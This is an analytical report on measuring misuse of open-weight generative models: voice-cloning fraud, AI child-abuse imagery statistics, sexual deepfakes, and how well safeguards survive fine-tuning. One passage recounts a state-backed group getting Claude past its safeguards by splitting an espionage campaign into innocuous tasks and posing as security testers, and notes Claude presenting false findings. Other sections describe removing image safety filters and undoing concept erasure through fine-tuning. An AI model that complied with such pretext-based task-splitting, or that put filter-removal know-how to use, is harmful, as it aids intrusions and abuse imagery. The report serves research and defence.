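The commercial service was probably cheaper and more convenient for someone who wanted one fake message and had no suitable graphics card. The open model's clearest advantage for a fraudster is privacy, as it is for the offenders who avoid closed image services. Microsoft logs requests to VibeVoice to detect abuse, but it can't log what people do with copies they run at home.

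### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people and recruited 604 listeners online. About half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were clones. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.

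The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, or about 64% overall, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips, but most clips lasted only a few seconds.

A larger study seems at first to have found much less convincing clones. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, using Cartesia Sonic 3, another commercial system. Listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker 59% of the time. But they also accepted two real recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, and they wrongly matched two different speakers 26% of the time. The two studies can be put on the same scale by asking how far a clone gets from "different person" to "same person":

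(clone − different speaker) / (same speaker − different speaker)

This gives about 0.81 for Barrington and colleagues and 0.77 for Tang and Groh. The comparison is rough, because one study reports medians and the other averages, but the clones were about equally convincing. Tang and Groh's raw figures are lower, possibly because their recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different.

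Listeners did even worse in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which came closer to real fraud by using 16 clips of simulated scam calls. On average, they did worse than if they had guessed, often taking the AI voices for human and the human ones for AI. Many relied on pauses, hesitations and emotion, which current systems can imitate. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training did not improve listeners' judgments.

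These experiments can't show how often a clone would fool a victim. Someone who hears what seems to be their daughter crying isn't calmly looking for signs of AI, and a phone line hides some of the flaws. But they know their daughter's voice well, whereas the listeners didn't identify the speaker in about 78% of the judgments that Tang and Groh collected. Tang and Groh also cite earlier work showing that people match familiar voices more accurately.

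The evidence comparing open and commercial quality is weaker still. Barrington and colleagues mention three earlier studies in which listeners were right 70%, 73% and 80% of the time. None of these studies used the best commercial systems. The ElevenLabs clones may have been harder to spot, but the earlier studies also used different speakers and older models. Tang and Groh ran a small extra test with CosyVoice 2, an open model, but it used ten other speakers and new listeners, so it wasn't a direct comparison with Cartesia's clones. A fair test would have the same listeners judge open and commercial clones of the same people.

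### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw VibeVoice

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 as a research tool for long conversations such as podcasts. By 5 September it had removed the code. Microsoft explained on the project's public page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't say what they had done, how many cases there were or whether anyone had lost money.

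Users copied the model almost immediately. vibevoice-community (2025), a group that maintains a copy of the code, dates its backup to 4 September, after Microsoft had taken down the original. AEmotion Studio dates the removal of the larger model to 5 September and traces its copy to one a user had uploaded the day before. On either account, copies existed by the time Microsoft explained itself. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and redistribute it. AEmotion Studio argues that this licence still applies.

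The copies have since become more useful than the original. The community group added a way to fine-tune the model on a new voice or language, and other users converted it to run on cheaper hardware. cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF* lists 1,890 downloads in a month for one converted version. The downloads show continuing interest but are not evidence of misuse, since people also want the model for podcasts and audiobooks.

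Microsoft itself didn't withdraw everything. Its download page for the smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered the weights in August 2026, and that version can also clone voices. Removing the official code made the model less convenient to use for anyone who didn't know about the copies, but no published figures show whether misuse fell.

Microsoft was more careful with its next speech generator, the real-time version of VibeVoice released in December 2025. It came with a fixed set of voices already converted into the form the model uses. Microsoft held back the component that converts new recordings, so users can't simply supply a sample of someone else's voice. Microsoft (2025) gave the risk of deepfakes as one reason and asked people who wanted a custom voice to contact the company. Others can still build on the weights, but they would have to restore the voice cloning that the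 first VibeVoice included.

### Why the added harm is hard to measure

Microsoft's statement is evidence that people misused an open voice model soon after its release, but it doesn't show that they did more harm than they could have done with ElevenLabs. The best-documented impersonation used a closed service. This evidence doesn't show whether open release increased voice fraud.

It is hard to tell from official fraud totals how much open voice-cloning models added. Agencies compile the totals largely from victims' reports, and a total for impersonation scams includes callers who used their own voices. Asking victims whether the voice was a clone wouldn't solve this, because they would often misjudge it. Suppose 1,000 people report scam calls, 100 of which used a clone, and they judge voices as accurately as the listeners in the ElevenLabs study. They would correctly report about 61 clones,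 but they would also report about 293 of the 900 human callers as AI. The official count would be 354, about three and a half times the true number, and only about one in six of those reports would be right. If nearly all the callers used clones, the same error rates would make the count too low. Even victims who correctly identified a clone couldn't tell by listening whether the model that made it had open weights.

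Faked images leave more evidence than cloned voices. Researchers could count LoRA files of named women on Civitai, see which base model each file needed and record how often people downloaded it. A voice model that works from one sample produces no such file. A fake phone call may also leave no recording, because many people don't record their calls, while a sexual picture can stay online for years. Even with a recording, an investigator may be able to identify the model but not the person who ran it.

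The added risk from open models could also grow without any improvement in the models themselves. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, told Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters but that companies should still do more to prevent misuse. Better consent checks would stop some people who won't bother to install a model. More determined people would then have a reason to switch to an open model such as VibeVoice, which they hardly needed when they only had to tick a box to confirm consent.

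## Why synthetic media harm could be counted and text misuse mostly could not

Fake sexual pictures, unlike most scam calls, leave a record that other people can find and count. Organisations that collect child abuse imagery also existed long before image generators. The two main ones, in Britain and the United States, began tracking AI in early 2023, within months of Stable Diffusion's release.

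### Who does the counting

Analysts can usually recognise CSAM on sight, but most researchers can't lawfully search for it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has legal permission to view, assess and keep it. Its main AI figures cover realistic images and videos, and it counts cartoons and drawings separately.

The American system depends on reports from companies. Under federal law, a company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025, and five of those sent more than three-quarters of the total.

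Victims can also recognise themselves in an image and report it without knowing anything about the software that made it. British children can ask the Report Remove service to block sexual images of themselves. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) says the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the image was fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

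These arrangements mostly cover children. A stranger can't tell from a picture of an adult whether she consented, and the American reporting duty doesn't cover non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults. Researchers studying adult victims therefore rely more on surveys and on public signs of demand, such as Civitai's download counts. Kamachee and colleagues cite a finding by the research company Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic NCII had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Downloads and visits measure interest in a tool, but not how many people it harmed.

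### One year, four rates of growth

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI images and videos as realistic CSAM in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF describes this as an increase of 26,385%, which is correct, but the percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figures gives approximate numbers for 2024, and quite different rates of growth.

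| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | −34% |

Someone could use the same data to claim that AI CSAM had surged, grown modestly or, for still images, declined. The IWF says its video total depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Its analysts also think some offenders switched from still images to video, although the IWF doesn't record this. The number of still images then rose sharply, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone.

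One offender's large collection could also add as much to these totals as many ordinary reports, because the average report contained about 36 images or videos in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

The growth of video is still convincing. Analysts were already finding thousands of AI images in 2024, but videos made up only about 0.2% of what they found. In 2025 the share was 43%. Searching harder wouldn't explain that rise, though searching in different places could explain some of it. The timing also fits the release of open video models such as HunyuanVideo and Wan, and the IWF suggests that such models may have contributed. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

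The count also misses a lot. The IWF can't see files that offenders keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks. Even when its analysts find a picture, they sometimes know it is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the event never happened. They could easily mistake an equally realistic picture of an unknown child for a photograph. As generators improve, the count of AI imagery may therefore become less complete.

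### A checkbox and 1.1 million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and concerned something else, so the apparent 300-fold increase in two years is misleading.

Amazon had been scanning the data it collected for training its models so that it could remove abuse images before a model learned from them. Its software computed a hash, a short code that identifies an image, for each file and compared it with the hashes of known CSAM. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

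Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a generated picture, a written request for one, an abuse photograph uploaded to a chatbot, or a match in training data. The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, or 78%.

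Many of Amazon's matches may not have been CSAM. The company had set its software to accept loose matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". It didn't tell NCMEC where the files came from, and Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes an NCMEC official calling the reports "inactionable".

NCMEC has since divided the 2025 total into categories.

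| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, from scanning training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and written prompts | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, with no written prompt included | over 145,000 |
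| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | over 133,000 |

Without Amazon, the categories add up to about 330,000 reports, but subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000. Rounding may explain some of the gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the last category at more than 200,000, which would account for nearly all of the gap. With either figure, at least 40% of the non-Amazon reports lack an explanation of how AI was involved.

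NCMEC combines three of the categories to count more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI CSAM. But most of those reports come from the category for engaging with or altering a file, which is rather vague and might include someone who uploaded an old abuse photograph and received no output.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". That now seems too reassuring, because NCMEC staff had labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated in the three years to the end of 2025. Companies had labelled only about 11,000 in that time, so they missed most of the generated files they sent. Meanwhile, a million reports of old material carried an AI label.

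The 2024 total may have a similar problem. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. Neither Pfefferkorn nor NCMEC says that these also carried the AI label, but if they did, they made up nearly half of the 67,000. The rest would still be a large increase on 4,700, but some of those reports also concerned other things, such as grooming guides and nudifying apps, according to Kamachee and colleagues, who cite the rise as evidence of a surge.

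The number of reports a company makes can rise for several reasons at once. MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material* says OpenAI made about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. More people might have been abusing its products, but the company might also have gained users or got better at detecting abuse. New laws can also increase reporting. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a 2024 law requiring companies to report it.

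NCMEC doesn't appear to have published a total for 2026. It says reports from Amazon and xAI became much more useful early in the year. If Amazon also sends far fewer reports, the next total could fall even while offenders make more pictures.

### Why the totals don't identify open models

The reporting duty makes abuse on companies' services easier to count than abuse on home computers. When somebody asks a closed image editor for a sexual version of a child's photograph, the operator can detect the request and report it. When somebody makes the same request to an open model at home, there is no operator to report it, and the abuse enters the statistics only if he shares the result or police find it on his computer.

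NCMEC's figures can't show whether open or closed models cause more abuse, because the company that reports the most attempts might have the best detection, while an open model used far more often might produce no reports. The Internet Watch Foundation can sometimes find the name of the model or LoRA in a picture's metadata, but offenders can remove the metadata. Neither organisation breaks down its published totals by model, so the case that open models matter depends on other evidence, such as what offenders write in their forums.

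### Asking people instead

A survey can reach people who never reported anything. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,314 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Forty-four percent had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery, and nearly one in five had made some or knew someone who had.

Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* reports that nearly a quarter of the teenagers who had seen such content said it showed them or somebody they knew personally, which is about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed. This doesn't mean that one teenager in ten was a victim, because the figure depends on their ability to recognise AI imagery, and several of them may have seen pictures of the same classmate.

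Some adults have also said in surveys that they made deepfakes. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% of more than 7,000 people surveyed in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. In a British survey described by the technology news site DIGIT, 5% of respondents had made a deepfake of some kind, and 34% of those, or 1.7% of all respondents, had made a sexual one of somebody they knew. The lower figure leaves out people who only shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes, so the two results are roughly compatible.

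Reporting errors can easily distort percentages this small. Some people will deny what they did, which makes the figures too low. But if 2% of respondents answer carelessly and half of those tick "yes", they add a percentage point to the result.

Even allowing for such errors, official counts seem to miss most victims. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM, while the UNICEF, ECPAT and Interpol survey estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been targets of sexual deepfakes within a year. The figures cover different countries and different kinds of images, but those differences could hardly explain a gap of several thousandfold.

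Some cases go uncounted because children often don't tell anyone. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), from the American child-protection nonprofit Thorn, lists shame, self-blame and fear of not being believed among the barriers. In its survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, 84% said deepfake nudes hurt the person shown, so a belief that the pictures are harmless doesn't seem to explain the silence. Surveys also miss victims who don't know a picture of them exists, and those who have seen one usually can't say which model made it.

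### What Anthropic could see of GTG-1002

Harmful text is much harder to collect than harmful pictures because so much of it looks ordinary. A fraudulent email may read like a real one from a bank. A criminal can search a company's network for weaknesses with the same program as a tester the company hired to check its security. The victim sees the theft but usually can't tell whether a language model helped.

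The best-known cases therefore come from the companies that run the models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its language model Claude write and run programs. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

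The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. They also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the important steps. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

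Anthropic could make that estimate because it had the requests sent to Claude. They arrived too quickly for a person to have typed them, and Claude was reading far more data than it wrote back, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files itself. An investigator with access only to the victims' computers would have struggled to reach the same conclusion, because the attackers mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools.

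Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody could have worked out the right number without the company's records.

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the targets might still have discovered the break-ins. But no AI company would have had logs of the group's requests, and investigators might have recorded the campaign as ordinary hacking. Whether an open model could have done the work in September 2025 is a separate question.

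### Banned accounts are not a count of attacks

Anthropic has since published figures for a larger group. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify and didn't say how many others the company banned. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, although they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

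The rating adds scores for the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so it doesn't measure harm done. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would give zero whenever one score was zero. Someone who wrote working malware but never used it therefore keeps the high scores for threat and the model's contribution. That is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means 832 accounts could represent many more or many fewer than 832 attacks.

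The account used in an attack may not belong to the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body.

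Such cases mean that "speculative" is no longer a fair description of AI-assisted hacking. They don't show how common it is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, which it says aren't typical, and because they include only people who used Claude. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored, just as some CSAM offenders avoid closed image services.

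### How to read a low count

Suppose each case of misuse has the same independent chance, d, of becoming public. If there are H cases, the chance that none of them becomes public is:

(1 − d)ᴴ

If there are 100 cases and each has a 1% chance of being discovered, there is about a 37% chance that nobody hears of any. With ten cases and a 50% chance of discovery for each, that falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an absence of reports is weak evidence that secret espionage isn't happening, and much stronger evidence for events that people could hardly miss.

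If a language model helped someone release a weapon that killed hundreds of people, everyone would know about the deaths, though investigators might never learn about the model. The lack of such attacks is therefore reasonable evidence that they are rare. It is much weaker evidence about failed attempts or what the next model will make possible, so researchers run experiments such as the laboratory trial with novices.

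People can also overestimate harms that are easy to count. Suppose two kinds of misuse each occur 10,000 times, and officials discover 10% of the cases of one and 0.1% of the other. They will record 1,000 cases and 10, and the first problem will look a hundred times as large. Totals also depend on what is counted as one case. One man can add a hundred pictures to a hotline's total in an afternoon, whereas GTG-1002's campaign against 30 organisations might count as one incident.

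The largest totals also do not reflect the worst harm. Amazon says its 1.1 million reports, the largest category in NCMEC's AI statistics for 2025, include no generated images, while one of NCMEC's smallest figures, 275, is a count of children.

A falling count can also mislead. According to Anthropic, publicly available attack software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself. If hackers ran such software with an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have fewer accounts to ban, and its records would show less misuse even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

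## Which safeguards survived modification by users

People with open weights can modify a model as well as send it requests. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, therefore count both kinds of work in the time needed to produce a forbidden picture:

T = t₁ + Q × t₂

Here t₁ is the time spent modifying the model, t₂ is the time it takes to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. On a service that doesn't allow modification, t₁ is zero, so the operator has to make Q very large. The developer of an open model has to raise t₁ instead, ideally until modifying the model takes about as much effort as training a new one. The usual ways of modifying a model take less than an hour on hardware that people can rent cheaply.

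The formula assumes that each person does the work alone. When somebody uploads the result as a LoRA, everyone who downloads it skips nearly all of t₁.

### Licences and separate filters

A licence can forbid a use but can't technically prevent it, so users don't need to modify the model to get around it. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for open weights. Of the ten popular open video models they examined, five had licences that prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections on the subject, but the model still accounted for more of the results they counted in sexual Reddit forums than any other. A licence might be more useful against a company selling a nudifying app, which can be identified and has money to lose, than against someone working at home.

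Users can remove Stable Diffusion's separate safety filter by making a small change to the software that runs the model, without training or extra hardware. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that it was also easy to get disturbing pictures past the filter while it was running. The filter looked for sexual content but not for violence or gore, and it was so poorly documented that people building apps on the model couldn't easily learn what it missed.

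The filter also blocked harmless pictures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) used other software to detect inappropriate images because this filter had a high false positive rate. A better filter would still be worth including because it could spare people pictures they didn't ask for and help honest app makers.

### Training a model to forget

Suppression changes the model's weights. In concept erasure, the developer trains a finished model further until it stops producing an unwanted subject. To restore the subject, a user has to either fine-tune the model, which requires example pictures, a suitable graphics card and some skill, or use a LoRA that someone else has trained.

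*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) tested how long erasure lasts. It took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which an earlier method had erased Van Gogh's style, and fine-tuned it on 20 imitation Van Goghs. The style returned within 100 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Fine-tuning the erased model to produce the style was essentially no harder than fine-tuning the original. Sexual content also returned quickly.

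GIFT, their own method, is meant to make relearning difficult. It alternates between two kinds of training. One uses acceptable pictures to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The other uses unwanted pictures and minimises:

L = −L_unwanted + β L_noise

L_unwanted is the model's error on the unwanted pictures, and the minus sign means that minimising L increases it. This isn't enough by itself, because a model can draw those pictures badly while its inner layers still hold the information needed to draw them well, which fine-tuning can recover. The second term therefore pushes the signals inside those layers towards random noise, and β sets the weight of that term.

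With GIFT, the Van Gogh style didn't reappear until about step 600. After that, the model began to copy the pictures used in the attack, but it still couldn't paint a cat in the style when asked. When Abdalla and colleagues tested for sexual content after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, the model was still producing noise or failed pictures. An earlier method, IMMA, also blocked relearning but damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects.

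Kamachee and colleagues cite this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps" of fine-tuning. The result is promising, but Abdalla and colleagues showed nothing beyond 2,500 steps, so it isn't known when the defence would fail. That much fine-tuning can also be done quickly. In one experiment, Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned a model for twice as many steps in 16 minutes on a single professional graphics processor.

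The attack on GIFT was also small, using part of a set of 40 sexual pictures. A determined group could collect thousands. Abdalla and colleagues protected the model against one subject at a time and acknowledge that GIFT "does not guarantee full immunity". For now, GIFT shows that suppression can survive a brief attack, whereas ordinary erasure did not.

### Removing sexual pictures from the training data

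Developers who filter training data remove unwanted pictures before training, so a user has to teach the model something new instead of recovering something hidden. Stability AI tried this in November 2022, three months after the first Stable Diffusion. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the company removed adult content using a classifier from LAION, the organisation that had assembled the training data.

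Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company removed NSFW images from Stable Diffusion v2 to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. A model trained on both can combine them to produce child sexual abuse material, even if its training data contained none.

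Stability AI released a later model, SDXL, in July 2023. Its technical report didn't say whether the training data contained sexual pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues think the company had gone back to including them. They counted the models on Civitai built on each version. The first two rows of the table are their figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | SDXL |
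|---|---|---|---|
| Models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-sexual models | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 28,000 |
| Sexual models as a share of all models | 33% | 17% | 41% |

Searches for sexual pictures gave a similar result, with 128 hits for 2.x, at least 179,000 for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

One company released an unfiltered model, then a filtered one, then an apparently unfiltered one, and sexual use fell and then rose again. This was a natural experiment, because no researcher controlled the changes in filtering. Kamachee and colleagues call the association strong but accept that other changes may have contributed.

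Those other changes could matter a lot. Between 1.x and 2.x, the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 199, but the number of non-sexual models also fell, by a factor of about 81. Most of the drop in sexual models therefore reflects how few people built anything on 2.x. If the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models had stayed the same as for 1.x, 2.x would have had about 456 sexual models instead of 186.

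The filter may be one reason people avoided 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". But Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the software that converts a prompt into vectors. Mostaque said the old encoder, from OpenAI, covered many celebrities and artists that the new one did not. Users' favourite prompts stopped working for a reason unrelated to nudity. Version 2.x also produced larger pictures, which Fortune (2022) judged noticeably better. SDXL changed the design again.

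The label "2.x" also covers more than one filter. A classifier gives each picture a score for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the developer chooses the score above which pictures are removed, so two developers who both say they filtered their data can mean very different things. After complaints, Stability AI made the filter less aggressive in version 2.1, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Hugging Face lists a cut-off of 0.98 for one form of that version, which would remove only pictures the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe. By contrast, *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.2 on another LAION collection and still kept more than 90% of the pictures.

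Artnet News predicted that others would soon release versions of 2.0 without the restrictions. A few did, but for most users it was easier to stay with 1.x. The count of 186 is therefore good evidence that people making sexual models didn't want the filtered version, but not that they made fewer sexual pictures overall.

### Wan reported a filter too

Alibaba's video model, Wan, is a counterexample. Its technical report says in one sentence that an internal safety model scored all the training data so that the company could filter out inappropriate content. Wan still became the leading open model for sexual video, as the Civitai counts showed.

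Alibaba didn't publish the cut-off, the classifier's accuracy or the share of data it removed, and it didn't answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. The filter may have been too lenient, or it may have worked reasonably well until users put the missing content back, since Civitai hosts thousands of LoRA files that make video models better at generating sexual content or more consistent.

Tencent reported no such filtering for HunyuanVideo, yet HunyuanVideo had a much smaller share of the sexual models in those counts. People making these models evidently cared more about other things than whether a developer claimed to have filtered its data. Wan may have made better videos or been easier to adapt. If so, a filter that drives people away from a mediocre model may not drive them away from the best one available.

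### Filtering out children instead

A developer could also take Mostaque's other option and remove pictures of children from the training data. Child-safety groups have recommended doing this when the data includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested how well this works.

Researchers first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94% of them but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a training set of billions of pictures, the missed 6% would amount to millions.

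They then trained small models from scratch on two public collections, with and without the filter. Because making CSAM is illegal and unethical, they tested instead whether the models could produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this harder and made the children in the pictures look at least six years older, but at most 12 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of success.

Fine-tuning removed most of that protection. Afterwards, a model trained on one of the collections needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered version, and a model trained on the other needed no extra attempts. The age gap shrank to about three years. When the researchers used DreamBooth to teach the models a particular child's face, filtered and unfiltered models did not differ significantly, although this part of the study was small.

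Even a perfect filter on the training data might not have helped. Creţu and colleagues simulated one by using Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The original model failed to produce the character in about a hundred attempts. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data offers "no protection to open-weight models". That is fair for anyone willing to fine-tune a model or download someone else's version, but too strong for a person who only types requests into the original, who would face the same small obstacle as on a closed service. The study also used images of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM, which is an imperfect substitute because the training data included plenty of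 glasses. If a developer removed sexual images as well, users would have more to put back, but the study didn't test that combination.

The Civitai figures are compatible with this experiment. Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person could do with a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues measured what many people chose to do when an unfiltered one was available.

### Testing a model that users will change

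Developers usually test a model by sending it requests and examining the results. These tests resemble what users of a closed service can do, but they omit fine-tuning, which an open model also allows. Kamachee and colleagues find that modified versions of open models are a major source of misuse.

Testing a model only by sending it requests can miss what it could do after modification. Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't draw the Pokémon character Sprigatito as released, but after fine-tuning, the success rate was 87%. A more useful test would have a team try to restore the forbidden ability and report how much data, time and money it took. The law prohibits testing this directly with CSAM, so developers have to rely on substitutes such as the glasses.

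Kamachee and colleagues looked for any mention of safeguards against sexual misuse in the English-language documents for ten popular open video models.

| Safeguard | Models for which developers reported it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 |
| Suppression after training | 0 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 |
| Testing after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Gradual release | 0 |
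| Licence that prohibits NCII | 5 |

Of all the developers contacted, only the team behind CogVideoX replied. It said briefly that it had filtered data and tested for sexual content, and the table includes that reply. Some of the others may have taken precautions without describing them, or described them in another language. The most commonly reported measure was a licence term, which is also the easiest to ignore.

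Gradual release could have let developers learn from users before giving up control of a model. A company could let people fine-tune the model on its own servers first, see what they tried to make, and add suppression or filter the data again before publishing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues note that a small company or university group would find this harder to afford.

### What filtering costs other users

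Filtering the training data can't separate legitimate uses of sexual image generation from abusive ones. Artists draw nudes, and adults can agree to appear in generated sexual images or make them of people who don't exist. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs the same abilities, or very similar ones, for these uses as for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and that some countries may protect the consensual versions as free expression.

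Filtering training data can also damage unrelated pictures. Stability AI's first filter removed harmless images by mistake, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which used a looser filter, drew bodies and hands better. In experiments by Creţu and colleagues, removing pictures of children made one model worse at drawing playgrounds and made both models draw older-looking mothers. A more accurate filter fixed some of these problems and caused others. They also describe an earlier model whose developers removed every picture of a person from the training data and then couldn't get the model to produce any picture of a person, harmful or harmless.

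Many users saw Stable Diffusion 2.0's filtering of sexual content as censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a group that wanted to raise money for unrestricted models, argued that a brush doesn't restrict what an artist can paint. Mostaque replied that people who wanted sexual content could fine-tune it back in. That was a reasonable answer for artists with the hardware to do so, but people making nonconsensual intimate imagery could get round the filter the same way.

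Much of the damage from Stability AI's filter fell on the company itself. On Civitai, users built about 113,000 models on Stable Diffusion 1.x but only about 1,100 on the filtered 2.x. They built about 47,000 on SDXL, for which the company apparently dropped the filter. Other improvements in SDXL may explain much of that recovery, but a developer that wants people to build on its models would have noticed that they rejected 2.x.

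## What can be undone after weights are released

Stability AI could filter the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it couldn't take back version 1, which most people went on using. Kapoor and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". A developer can work with hosting sites to stop further downloads, but nobody can recall the copies people already have.

However, most people who misuse a model also depend on websites to find it and on other people's software to run it. Companies or governments can still remove some of those websites and tools.

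| What someone might withdraw | Who can still affect it |
|---|---|
| Copies on people's own computers | Nobody can recall them, though a state can make possession a crime and seize the copies police find |
| The official download | The developer or the hosting site can remove it at once |
| Convenient access through websites and apps | Operators can block requests or close a tool, and a state can take them to court |
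| Support and attention | Payment companies, computing suppliers and hosting sites can withdraw theirs, but volunteers may replace it |

### Cleaning the LAION-5B dataset

In March 2022, LAION published LAION-5B, a collection of image links and captions used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. 404 Media put the full count at 3,226 suspected cases and said outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them.

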